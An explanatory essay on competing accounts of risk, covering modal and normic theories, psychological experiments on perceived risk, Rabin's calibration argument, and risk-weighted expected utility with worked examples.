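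In 2015 the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued that probability is the wrong measure of risk, even when the outcomes are equally bad. He imagined a bomb in a populated area that will explode only if six particular numbers come up in a lottery, at odds of 14 million to one. A second bomb, which he stipulated has the same odds of exploding, will do so only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, a very weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen chooses to say a complete sentence in Polish in her next speech. If the bombs would do equal damage, their expected disutilities are equal, but Pritchard considered the lottery bomb far riskier because it could easily explode.

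His account uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. A world is close if little about the actual world would have to change to produce it. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a worn-out car that is always on the brink of breaking down. On the modal account, the risk of an event depends on the closeness of the nearest world where it happens. The lottery bomb explodes in a close world, because only a few balls would have to fall differently, while the other bomb explodes only in worlds very unlike ours.

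The example is less decisive than it looks because its odds are hard to believe. Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker about a ten-goal upset much like Pritchard's and were quoted odds of 5,000 to one. Three independent events at those odds have a combined probability of one in 125 billion, about 9,000 times lower than Pritchard's figure. People who think the lottery bomb is riskier may not accept that the probabilities are equal.

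Ebert and colleagues also object to what the modal account implies about actual events. Suppose someone is about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house and wonders whether the wall contains asbestos. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so if the wall does contain asbestos, the modal account implies that the risk is as high as it can be. The person can therefore judge the risk low only by assuming there is no asbestos. In *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) add a neighbour with a similar house and the same evidence. If only one of the two walls contains asbestos, the account implies that the neighbours face different risks, although they should take the same precautions.

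Pritchard replies that the actual risk can differ from a reasonable assessment of it, as with any objective feature of the world. Smith (2023), in *An objection to the modal account of risk*, maintains that the objection stands. The driller can reasonably judge that the modal risk is low only if they can reasonably judge that the wall is free of asbestos, in which case they no longer need to ask about the risk. Probability avoids this problem because it can be low, given the evidence, even if the wall contains asbestos.

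### Events that would need explaining

Ebert, Smith and Durbach propose a normic account, on which the risk of an event depends on how normal it would be, given the evidence. "Normal" here means needing no special explanation, rather than frequent. When a car won't start and its owner says "that's not normal", they mean that something must explain it, such as a dead battery. The weakest horse winning by ten furlongs would also need a special explanation, but any particular set of lottery numbers wouldn't, even though it is very improbable. The normic account therefore gives the same result as Pritchard's for the two bombs, but doesn't make every actual event maximally risky, since abnormal things do happen.

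The account also supports a common way of reasoning about risk. Suppose you can be late for a meeting only if your car breaks down or you get stuck in traffic. If each has a low risk, it seems natural to conclude that the risk of being late is low. Criminal courts reason similarly when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt for each element of theft separately. This reasoning is valid for normality, because being late is exactly as normal as the more normal of the two ways it could happen, but not for probability, because many small chances can add up to a large one.

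For an engineer, however, this is a serious defect. A machine with twenty independent faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure, has an 18% chance of failing. If each failure would be equally abnormal, its normic risk is the same as that of a machine with only one of the faults. Rasmussen's team added up such chances because a reactor with more ways to fail is more dangerous.

### Adding tickets to a lottery

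A fair lottery shows how both new accounts differ from one based on probability. Suppose you lose 1,000 if one particular ticket is drawn out of 100, as in prospect C. If the organisers increase the number of tickets to a million, your probability of losing falls from 1% to one in a million. But the losing draw still requires no larger change to the world, and no more explanation, than any other draw. Lundgren, in *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, notes that closeness and normality don't depend on the number of tickets.

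Ebert and colleagues use a third bomb to acknowledge the problem. It explodes only if six particular numbers come up in a lottery with balls numbered up to 99. The odds against this are about a billion to one, but on both accounts the bomb is as risky as the original lottery bomb. If the new lottery drew only five balls, an explosion would still be less probable than with the original bomb, but the new bomb would arguably be riskier on the modal account because fewer balls would have to fall in the right way.

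Lundgren argues that neither account is suitable for making decisions, partly because of uncertainty. To judge how close or normal an outcome is, we have to rank it against other possibilities, which we don't have to do to assign it a probability. The modal account also requires us to know what the actual world is like. By contrast, O'Sullivan and Mace argue that ordinary people often lack the statistics and mathematics to calculate a probability, but can easily tell whether something would need explaining. Each point seems right in some circumstances. An insurer with long records can estimate probabilities more easily than closeness, while a runner with no symptoms can see without consulting any records that a heart attack would be surprising.

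Lundgren also questions whether we can rank events by how much explanation they need. Defenders give the example of a bus ride that normally takes no more than 20 minutes, so a longer ride would need explaining. Lundgren points out that abnormal events may need no explanation in abnormal situations. During a blizzard, a late bus is unsurprising and a punctual one might need explaining. Defenders can answer that normality depends on the evidence, which now includes the blizzard, but they still need a way to compare a late bus with other kinds of events, such as a burst pipe.

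The other main objection concerns radical change. Electricity, flight and smartphones transformed the world, and a transformed world is by definition very unlike the present one. The modal account therefore implies that the risk of any such change is low. Lundgren remarks that people who worry about an existential catastrophe from AI would hardly accept that reason for calling the risk low. The normic account gives an arbitrary result, since a transformation might make the world either more normal or less.

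Ignoring probability in this way could lead to larger losses. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of happening. The first would cause a loss of 1,000 and could easily happen, while the second would cause a loss of 1,100 but only through a strange chain of events. If the strangeness makes the second hazard count as the smaller risk, someone who minimises risk will accept it to avoid the first. Over 10,000 such choices, this person will lose about 110,000 instead of 100,000. Lundgren claims that the problem arises however we combine severity with closeness or normality. A rule that ranked hazards by severity first, and used closeness only to break ties, would avoid the problem, but it would also rank an almost impossible loss of 1,001 as a greater risk than a certain loss of 1,000.

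### More than one kind of risk

Few of the critics want to abandon probability altogether. Ebert and colleagues suggest that our ordinary idea of risk has two versions, one based on probability and one on normality, and that neither is the only correct one. They exclude the modal account because of the asbestos problem. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, adds normic risk to decision theory only to identify risks small enough to ignore.

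O'Sullivan and Mace accept all three accounts and give each a role. They think the purpose of a concept of risk is to guide decisions so as to reduce harm when we are uncertain. For one person making one decision, they think normality usually serves this purpose best. Someone with no sign of heart disease can reasonably think their risk of dying in a marathon is low, because such a death would need explaining.

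A city council deciding whether to hold a marathon needs probabilities. If one runner in 100,000 dies and 10,000 take part, there is about a 10% chance that someone will die. Any death would be abnormal, so the normic risk of a death is still low, but the council has good reason to provide defibrillators. O'Sullivan and Mace reserve the modal account for risks that nobody has any evidence about, such as an undetected asteroid on course to hit Earth.

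Their case for using normality in individual decisions is weaker. They imagine a runner who has an even chance of having inherited a parent's heart condition. Dying in the marathon would not be especially abnormal for this runner, so the normic risk is higher, though they still consider the probability of death reasonably low. But on their illustrative figures, this runner is about 25 times as likely to die as the average runner. The probability therefore reflects the extra danger too, and the runner can also use it to decide how much enjoyment or prize money would justify that danger.

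Lundgren thinks the alternatives have no clear advantage for making decisions, so he rejects pluralism in that context. He allows that closeness and normality may still help explain how people without technical training perceive risk.

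## What people judge when they judge risk

Philosophers who defend closeness or normality appeal to how people ordinarily judge risk. Psychologists have measured these judgments since the 1960s, mostly with gambles for small sums. They usually ask people how risky some gambles are and, separately, how much they would like to play them. If risk is expected disutility, anyone who maximises expected utility should rank the gambles in exactly opposite orders on the two questions. If people treat risk as one consideration among several, the rankings need not be opposites.

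The method works only if people asked about risk don't just report dislike. In *A Descriptive Measure of Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (1988) told her subjects to rate how risky each gamble was, not whether they would like to play it, and deliberately left "risk" undefined. The two judgments probably still overlap, because people tend to see attractive things as less risky. Alhakami and Slovic suggested in 1994 that a general good or bad impression affects both. But *What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023) cites a 1992 experiment that supports the view that people have distinct ideas of risk and benefit.

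### From variance to conjoint expected risk

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1969 that people choosing among gambles compromise between a high expected value and the level of risk they like best. Someone who finds a gamble not risky enough may prefer a riskier one, so the theory needs a measure of risk that is independent of preference. Coombs assumed that, among gambles with the same expected value, risk rises with the amount a person could lose, but he did not otherwise specify the measure.

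In 1970 Alexander Pollatsek and Amos Tversky turned some earlier assumptions about risk into axioms and derived a formula for it, a weighted sum of a gamble's variance and its mean, with a negative weight on the mean. Under this formula, a coin toss to win or lose $100 is riskier than one to win or lose $10 because its variance is higher. Subtracting $50 from both outcomes makes either bet riskier, because the mean falls while the variance stays the same.

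Coombs and Bowen tested this a year later by changing a gamble's skewness while keeping its mean and variance fixed. For example, one gamble might offer a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing 75 cents, while its mirror image would offer an 80% chance of winning 75 cents and a 20% chance of losing $3. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 2.25. Ratings of risk changed systematically with skewness, so mean and variance alone could not explain them. In other experiments, adding the same amount to every outcome changed a gamble's perceived risk, which rules out variance, or any other measure of spread around the average, as the sole measure of perceived risk.

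Luce and Weber (1986), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Conjoint, Expected Risk*, replaced this formula with one that treats gains and losses separately. They assumed that judgments of risk obey the independence axiom. They also assumed that, among gambles with only gains or only losses, multiplying all the stakes by the same number never changes which gamble is riskier. If one gamble for cents is riskier than another, it stays riskier when the cents become dollars. With some technical conditions, these assumptions leave only powers and logarithms of the amounts, and Luce and Weber excluded logarithms because they have no limit as an amount approaches zero. The result is

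R(X) = A₀·P(X = 0) + A₊·P(X > 0) + A₋·P(X < 0)
  + B₊·E[X^k₊ | X > 0]·P(X > 0) + B₋·E[|X|^k₋ | X < 0]·P(X < 0).

The three A parameters are weights for the chances of breaking even, winning and losing. The B and k parameters determine how much the sizes of the gains and losses matter. All seven can differ from person to person.

Conjoint expected risk gives each outcome a score and averages the scores, weighted by probability. For example, a loss of x scores A₋ + B₋·x^k₋. The formula therefore has the same mathematical form as expected disutility. Someone who equates risk with expected disutility could adopt it if the scores also determined what people prefer.

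### A different scale from preference

In the experiment that tested the formula, ten students rated 30 gambles in each of four sessions. None of the gambles could break even, so the formula needed only six parameters. After Weber adjusted for the number of parameters, the formula accounted for an average of 69% of the variation in a student's ratings, compared with 58% for Pollatsek and Tversky's formula. No formula could have done much better, because each student's ratings varied from one session to the next.

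With Weber's figures for one student, the formula predicts a risk rating of 348, on a scale from 0 to 700, for a 10% chance of winning $12 and a 90% chance of losing $4. If both chances are 50%, the predicted rating falls to 278. The same parameters give 232 for the gamble that usually loses 75 cents and 315 for its mirror image, which has a 20% chance of losing $3. So this student's formula rates the larger loss as riskier, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

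The students also rated how much they liked the gambles. The correlations between their risk and preference ratings ranged from −0.62 to −0.87, so they generally liked riskier gambles less. Luce and Weber concluded that risk and preference are distinct judgments. However, inconsistent ratings would keep the correlation above −1 even if the two judgments were exact opposites. For five students, the squared correlation was at least 0.14 below the reliability of their risk ratings. For the other five, it was close to that reliability or above it. The formula also fitted preferences less well than risk, but the evidence from this small group is modest.

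Luce and Weber also reported that the size of possible gains mattered much more for preference than for risk. Weber later found that a programming error had made the paper's parameter estimates for risk wrong, so this comparison is less reliable. Her corrected exponents for the students were still small, between 0.11 and 0.44. With an exponent of 0.25, doubling a loss raises the term for its size by only 19%. She inferred that the students paid less attention to the size of possible gains and losses than to their probability.

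Gains did lower perceived risk, however. Some critics thought this impossible, because a gamble that can only win seems to involve no risk. Luce and Weber replied that someone who hopes to win at least a certain amount may see a risk of falling short. On that reading, the gain in prospect D makes it less risky, as the original equation implies.

The formula has known limits. In 1985 Keller, Sarin and Martin Weber found a version of the Allais paradox in judgments of risk, so people's ratings sometimes violate independence too. Luce and Weber acknowledged that this counted against their assumption. Elke Weber tested the formula on four schoolteachers. Parameters estimated from four-outcome gambles predicted their ratings of three-outcome gambles fairly well, but parameters from two-outcome gambles did much worse for three of the teachers. She suspected that people use special strategies for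 two-outcome gambles. If so, reactions to prospects as simple as B, C and D may be a poor guide to how people judge more complicated risks.

### What investors call risky

In *What Drives Risk Perception?* (2020), Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues ran a far larger test, with 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Each participant saw nine histograms, each showing the yearly returns of a different investment. All had an average return of 6%, but they differed in standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. Participants rated how risky each investment was and how likely they would be to invest in it, on scales from 1 to 7.

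The table gives the estimated effect of each change on a symmetric distribution with a standard deviation of 16% and ordinary tails.

| Change | Perceived risk: professionals | Perceived risk: laypeople | Willingness to invest: professionals | Willingness to invest: laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation doubled to 32% | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Negative skewness | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.36 |
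| Positive skewness | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Heavier tails | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Doubling the standard deviation had no significant effect on perceived risk, even among professionals, whose industry routinely measures risk that way. Positive skewness made an investment seem riskier, even though it puts the longest tail on the side of gains. When the average stays fixed, a few large gains have to come with more frequent small losses. The probability of a loss accounted for 85% of the differences among the nine average risk ratings for professionals, and 79% for laypeople. None of the eight other measures tested, including semivariance, expected loss, maximum loss and value at risk, predicted both risk ratings and willingness to invest nearly as well.

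These percentages describe averages over thousands of people. Individual ratings varied much more, and changes in the shape of the distribution explained less than 5% of that variation. The comparison of the nine measures was also exploratory, and participants had to work out the chance of a loss from the histograms. We can't safely conclude from the survey that people find the sure loss A riskier than C, because the investments in it all had a positive average return and none had a single rare and very large loss like C's.

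The survey results are hard to reconcile with the view that risk is expected disutility, as well as with the view that it is variance. An investor with logarithmic utility who put everything into one of the symmetric investments would value it about the same as a sure gain of 5% if the standard deviation were 16%, but only about 1% if it were 32%. Expected disutility therefore rises sharply for such an investor, yet the participants' perceived risk hardly changed. Their willingness to invest did fall, as expected utility theory predicts for anyone who is risk-averse, so they seem to have disliked the extra spread without seeing it as additional risk.

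Holzmeister and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on Weber's later work. Weber and Milliman found in 1997 that changing the available alternatives can change how risky an option seems. People asked about investing also think about not investing, and a wide spread may look riskier next to that safe option than it does alone. If so, a single rating doesn't capture all the perceived risk that affects a choice, which would weaken the survey's evidence that people distinguish risk from preference.

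### What managers call risky

Christoffersen and colleagues extended the research to business decisions, with 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized Danish firms. Each saw one hypothetical investment, scaled to the size of their firm, with the chances and returns of a worst, a middle and a best case. The managers perceived more risk when the worst case was more likely or involved a bigger loss, and when the investment was larger. The returns in the middle and best cases had no significant effect. This result fits earlier interviews by Zur Shapira, in which 80% of managers asked for the worst outcome or maximum loss when they assessed an uncertain prospect. It fits less well with the students' ratings, in which possible gains lowered the perceived risk.

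If the managers had multiplied probability by loss, the size of the loss should have mattered more when the loss was more likely. Raising a loss from 10 to 20 adds 1 to the expected loss if its probability is 10%, but 5 if its probability is 50%. The researchers found no such interaction between probability and loss, and they argue that this challenges measures based on expectations, including expected utility.

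The finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because a rating from 1 to 7 need not rise in proportion to what it measures. Suppose managers multiply the probability p by the loss L, and their ratings follow the logarithm of this expected loss. Since log(p × L) = log p + log L, the effects of p and L on the ratings would add, and the ratings would show no interaction even though the managers had multiplied the two.

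A second result is harder to reconcile with equating risk and expected disutility. Among the 3,041 managers who described their willingness to take risks, that willingness had no correlation with how risky they found the investment, though it did affect how attractive they found it. If they were judging expected disutility, cautious managers should have given higher risk ratings, unless they also used the scale differently. The managers apparently distinguished how risky a project was from how much they minded the risk, much as economists separate riskiness from risk aversion.

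### Dread and control

One gamble or investment differs from another mainly in money and probability, but hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power differ in many other ways. From the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate each hazard's risk and other characteristics, such as whether people were exposed to it voluntarily, whether they could control it and how much they dreaded it. This became known as the psychometric approach.

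In one study of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. The League members, however, estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any of the other hazards.

Slovic and his colleagues found that many of the characteristics tended to occur together. One group, which they called "dread risk", included dread, lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Another included being new, unfamiliar to science, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. Dread risk was the better predictor of how risky laypeople thought a hazard was.

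A defender of the equation has two replies. First, the League members' estimates of deaths in an average year leave out the rare reactor disaster that people fear, so the number of deaths they expected overall may have been much higher. Second, expected disutility can include more than deaths. If people think it worse to die in an accident they could not control, or to live in dread of one, then the lack of control and the dread belong in the disutility of the outcomes.

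The second reply is reasonable when there is independent evidence of what people care about, such as how much more they would pay to avoid an involuntary hazard than a voluntary one with the same death rate. Without such evidence, an analyst could explain any rating by adding disutility until the total matched it. The equation would then predict nothing, because it would fit any finding. Slovic's results do refute the narrower claim that laypeople mean expected deaths when they talk about risk.

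### Equal risks and unequal preferences

Ebert and colleagues tested whether people distinguish two equally probable ways of reaching the same bad outcome, which money gambles can't show. They presented Pritchard's two bombs to 105 people. Most judged the risks equal, as both probability and expected disutility imply. About one in three thought the lottery bomb was riskier, as the closeness and normality accounts imply.

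Yet most participants preferred to face the bomb that depended on the horse race, the football match and the Queen, so some of them preferred one bomb while judging the two equally risky. Equating risk with expected utility can't explain this if the explosions are equally likely and equally bad. Ebert and colleagues mention that people often prefer to bet on subjects they think they know about, so sports fans might like the second bomb better without finding it less risky. Doubts about the stated odds explain less, because people who thought the second bomb was less likely to explode would presumably have called it less risky too.

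The survey also asked about the risk of an explosion, whereas the investment studies asked how risky a whole project was. *A unified theory of risk* (2024) notes that philosophers disagree about whether an event's disutility adds to its riskiness. Buchak and Gardiner hold that it does, while Ebert and colleagues argue against it. The managers' ratings rose with the size of the possible loss, but that doesn't show that the same is true for single events. People may consider severity when they call an investment risky but not when they speak of the risk of rain.

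### Ordinary use and technical definitions

In the experiments so far, people's use of the word "risk" depends most clearly on the chance of a loss. The size of the loss, dread and sometimes possible gains also affect it. Variance explains their use of the word poorly, which undermines Markowitz's remark that "variance of return" could usually replace "risk" in financial writing. Friedman and colleagues checked the ten most frequently downloaded finance papers with "risk" in the title on a large research database in 2012. Six used the word for exposure to harm, three for dispersion and one for both.

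A defender of the equation can accept all of this and still recommend expected disutility as a technical definition. Physicists say that a person holding a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it, and a survey of tired travellers could not prove the physicists wrong. A technical term has to be clear and useful, and people's intuitive ratings may contain mistakes that a safety agency would want to avoid. Weber herself thought a company could choose parameters for her formula that reflected its goals, then test how far its employees' perceptions of risk deviated from that standard.

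Ordinary usage gives some support to the version of the equation that counts only harms. Friedman and colleagues prefer expected loss to standard deviation because it measures harm directly. They found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two measures across 121 lotteries whose outcomes were spread evenly between a loss and a gain, but −0.12 across another 121 with more varied shapes. Switching measures would therefore often change which lottery counted as riskier.

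However, someone who recommends a definition can no longer argue that people have meant expected disutility by "risk" all along. The definition also has to work when experts talk to the public. At the time of Holzmeister and colleagues' survey, investment funds in the European Union had to calculate a risk indicator from past volatility and show it to customers, but volatility made no difference to how risky the participants found an investment. An agency that published expected disutilities as "risks" could mislead in the same way, since many readers would take a higher figure to mean a higher chance of loss.

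## Whether a curved utility function can explain all caution

People may use "risk" to mean something other than expected disutility and still choose as expected utility theory predicts. Perhaps a curved utility function explains every case in which someone accepts a lower average gain to avoid uncertainty. A theory of choice would then need no separate measure of risk or attitude to it.

### Refusing a small bet

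Many people would refuse an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. With logarithmic utility, only someone with a fortune below 1,100 would refuse it. A more sharply curved function could explain why richer people refuse too, but it would have absurd consequences for large bets. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

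We can prove this by assuming only that the utility function u is increasing and concave. Let s be the utility the agent would lose by losing 100 from their present wealth w:

s = u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because the agent refuses the bet at w, a gain of 110 is worth at most s.

- **Gains.** The agent would also refuse the bet with 110 more, so the second 110 is worth no more than the 100 just below it. That 100 is the upper part of the first 110, so by concavity it is worth at most 10/11 of the first 110. The second 110 is therefore worth at most (10/11)s, the third at most (10/11)²s, and so on. All possible gains together are worth at most s × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11s.
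- **Losses.** Divide the wealth below w into slices of 100. The first slice is worth s, and by concavity the second is worth at least s. Because the agent would refuse the bet at w − 200, the third slice is worth at least as much as the 110 just above it. That 110 consists of the second slice and the bottom tenth of the first, so it is worth at least 1.1s. By the same reasoning, every slice is worth at least 1.1 times the slice two above it. Losing ten slices costs at least 2s × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2s.

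A loss of 1,000 costs at least 12.2s and no gain is worth more than 11s, so the agent must refuse.

The absurdity comes from how fast money has to lose its value. Once the agent has gained 8,800, another 110 is worth less than a two-thousandth as much as the first 110. Bengt Hansson had already found a special case in 1988, showing that someone with an exponential utility function who is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21 or nothing will also prefer the $7 to a 38% chance of any sum.

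The agent doesn't have to refuse at every level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when their wealth is $340,000.

Rabin concludes that expected utility theory gives the wrong explanation of caution about modest stakes. The statistician Andrew Gelman draws a different lesson in the blog post *The notion of a geocentric universe has come under criticism from Copernican astronomy*. He agrees that no sensible utility curve explains such caution, but thinks utility theory is an excellent guide to how people should choose, and that it shows why such caution makes no financial sense. If he is right, a defender of the equation can keep expected disutility as a standard for rational choice. But for small stakes it will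 be almost the same as expected loss, so it won't reflect the caution people actually show.

### Income, wealth and background risk

Rabin's proof assumes that utility depends on total wealth. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, point out that the theory's axioms don't require this. If utility depends on income, meaning the gain or loss itself, refusing the bet reveals the curve's shape only near zero income. The proof then can't use different levels of wealth to infer the shape of the rest of the curve.

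In one of Cox and Sadiraj's examples, the utility of a gain or loss y is √(200 + y) − √200 for amounts up to 100 either way, and the curve continues as a straight line beyond that in each direction. A person with this utility function refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, but accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining anything above about 1,692. But a person whose utility depends only on income will put the same amount into a risky asset whether they are rich or poor. Cox and Sadiraj find that implausible, so they also propose a utility function that takes income and initial wealth as separate inputs.

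Others doubt that people refuse small bets at every level of wealth. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) tested this by varying how much money 590 students started with in each choice. For example, a student might choose between keeping $15 and taking an even chance of losing $8 of it or gaining $10, and in another choice face the same bet starting from $135. The estimated chance of choosing the safe option fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135. *Schooling and small stakes risk aversion* (Fakir, 2021) found a similar decline among 900 poor people in rural Bangladesh, who were risk-averse when their laboratory wealth was low but not significantly so when it was high.

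These results undermine Rabin's premise, but they don't fit utility of total wealth well either. An extra $120 is a small part of most people's wealth, even for many students, so it is odd that it would make cautious people bold. The students may have compared the possible loss with the money in front of them, as a utility function for income would allow.

*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to many theories that reject expected utility, and a later result doesn't depend on any particular theory. Risk-weighted expected utility does seem to avoid Rabin's own result. Bob, whose risk function is r(p) = p² and who values money linearly, refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, because he values it at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −47.5. But he will accept an even chance of losing 1,000 if the possible gain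 is above 3,000.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that most people's wealth is already uncertain. Suppose Bob hopes to end the year with at least 50,000, and is offered a coin flip that wins him 110 or loses him 100. The bet can help only if he would otherwise fall short by 110 or less, and it can hurt only if he would otherwise have less than 100 to spare. In either case, the chance that the coin changes whether he reaches his target is 50%. If his wealth is uncertain enough, he is more likely to be in the first situation than the second, because it covers a wider range of wealth, so the bet raises his chance of reaching 50,000. With enough background risk, the same is true of every target, so anyone who wants more money and considers their wealth as a whole will accept the bet.

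The amount of background risk needed depends on the bet's Aumann–Serrano riskiness, which is about 1,100. A standard deviation of 2,000 is enough for two distributions with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Mu and colleagues estimate that someone with $100,000 in a US share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Yet they cite a survey in which 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550.

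The remaining explanation is that people judge each bet in isolation. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that they do so because the amounts in a bet come to mind more easily than their background wealth. So no rule that people apply to their total wealth, including a curved utility function, can explain all caution.

### Writing the risk into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can also redescribe the outcomes. For someone who would regret passing up a sure million, winning nothing in Allais's first choice is "nothing, with regret". That is worse than winning nothing in the second choice, so the two preferences no longer conflict.

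Regret can't explain every case. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone near the end of life whose children will receive the money and never learn how the draw worked. Nobody will feel regret, but the person may still prefer the sure thing. The textbook therefore counts the risk as part of the outcome, which becomes "nothing, after an avoidable risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach the "refinement strategy" and lists the philosopher Richard Pettigrew among its defenders.

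To see how far this approach can go, we can calculate how much Bob's risk-weighted score for each test prospect falls below its ordinary expected utility. We then subtract that amount from the utility of every outcome of the prospect, to represent how much worse off he is for having run the risk.

| Prospect | Cost of the risk | Outcomes including that cost | Expected disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
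| A | 0 | −10 for certain | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10% chance of −109, otherwise −9 | 19 |
| C | 9.9 | 1% chance of −1,009.9, otherwise −9.9 | 19.9 |
| D | 45 | Even chance of −145 or +35 | 55 |

The last column matches Bob's risk-weighted scores with the sign reversed. He now counts as an expected-utility maximiser, although none of his choices has changed.

If we allow every redescription, expected utility no longer excludes any pattern of choice. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. The cycle disappears if we say that "Cardiff instead of Bangkok" and "Cardiff instead of Amsterdam" are different outcomes. The textbook accepts this, but argues that scientists can test many respectable theories only together with other assumptions. For example, we know that players in a world chess tournament want to win, so one who sees a checkmate and deliberately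 plays a losing move is not maximising expected utility, unless we invent some further desire.

Bob's redescription excludes some preferences, because a formula fixes the penalty for each risk. For example, he still can't prefer a sure 100 to an even chance of 100 or 101. But this restriction comes from his risk function, and expected utility contributes only the averaging at the end.

Redescription also undermines von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility with lotteries. The textbook illustrates the problem with Mark Machina's story of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child directly, because the toss is fair. If we redescribe the outcomes to reflect this, one becomes "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery", and another is the same for Ben. No lottery can have these outcomes as prizes,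 so we can't measure their utility by asking the mother how much she would like such a lottery. The textbook considers this a real drawback, but notes that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a way to derive utility from preferences among propositions instead.

The claim that risk is expected disutility faces an even bigger problem. B's expected disutility of 19 consists of 10 for the possible loss and 9 for the risk. We had to know how much the risk mattered to Bob before we could calculate the total, so the total can't be what we meant by the risk.

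### Bets that repeat

According to another argument, an attitude to risk may be distinct from utility but makes hardly any difference over a lifetime. Rabin retells the economist Paul Samuelson's story of a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. A hundred such bets gain $5,000 on average, with a one in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson proved in 1963 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse one such bet at every level of wealth in a wide enough range must also refuse the set of a hundred.

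Bob is more flexible. He scores one bet at −25 and two together at −12.5, so he refuses both offers. But he scores three together at about +9, and a hundred at over $4,000. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that people like Bob should choose as if they were risk-neutral. We face risky choices throughout our lives, and the best overall plan is nearly always to take the option with the higher average. Under "resolute choice", the rule Thoma finds most plausible, an agent should make each choice according to the best overall plan. Bob should then accept even a single offer of Samuelson's bet, as long as he will face enough other risky choices later.

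In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson answers that the agreement has many exceptions. Someone with an exponential utility function never changes their mind, however often the bet repeats. A risk-averse agent still prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average. And when the averages of the two options differ only slightly, agreement may take longer than a lifetime.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101, which cures 1.01 people on average. With square-root utility, an agent prefers to repeat the gamble only if the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is about 5,060. For an agent with Bob's risk function, Wilkinson gives 11, but this must be an error. Under Buchak's formula, 11 repetitions of the gamble are worth about 1.1, against 11 for the sure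 cures. The gamble doesn't overtake the sure cures until about 320,000 repetitions, which makes Wilkinson's case stronger.

Large stakes are another exception. Ten thousand of Samuelson's bets have a standard deviation of $15,000, which does very little to offset an even chance of losing $1 million. Political leaders deciding whether to go to war can't rely on later decisions to average out the result. Wilkinson reasonably adds that a disagreement between two theories still matters even if it is only about such decisions.

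The argument also requires gains and losses to add up independently. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a series of start-up companies, each with a 20% chance of returning an investment tenfold and an 80% chance of losing it all. The average return is double the stake, but someone who puts all their money into each one in turn will almost certainly be bankrupt after ten rounds.

Where the long-run argument works, it supports a simple version of the equation, in which the disutility of a loss is proportional to its size. An agency that deals with thousands of small, independent hazards can minimise expected harm and ignore the spread of possible outcomes. The argument does not support the simple version for a hazard that could destroy a whole city at once.

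### Plans that come apart

Critics of Buchak's rule also argue that anyone who violates independence will make plans and then abandon them. Clara, the agent from earlier with the Allais preferences, has r(p) = p² and square-root utility for money in millions. In Allais's first choice, she scores the sure million at 1 and the riskier option at 0.992.

In a two-stage version of the choice, an official draws one of the 100 tickets and announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, Clara gets $1 million. If not, she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

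Before the draw, Clara plans to take the million, because planning to gamble is equivalent to the bolder option. Suppose the official then announces that the number is 11 or lower. The million still scores 1, but the gamble scores (10/11)² × √5, or about 1.85, so Clara abandons her plan and gambles. An expected-utility maximiser would never switch like this, because the 11% chance of reaching the second stage makes the difference between the two plans smaller but doesn't change which one is better.

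Someone could take advantage of Clara. If she starts with the bolder option, she will give up $10,000 of any prize to exchange it for the sure million. If she then learns that the number is 11 or lower, she will gladly exchange back. If the number is higher, she keeps the million, which the bolder option would also have paid. In both cases, any prize she wins is $10,000 smaller than if she had never traded.

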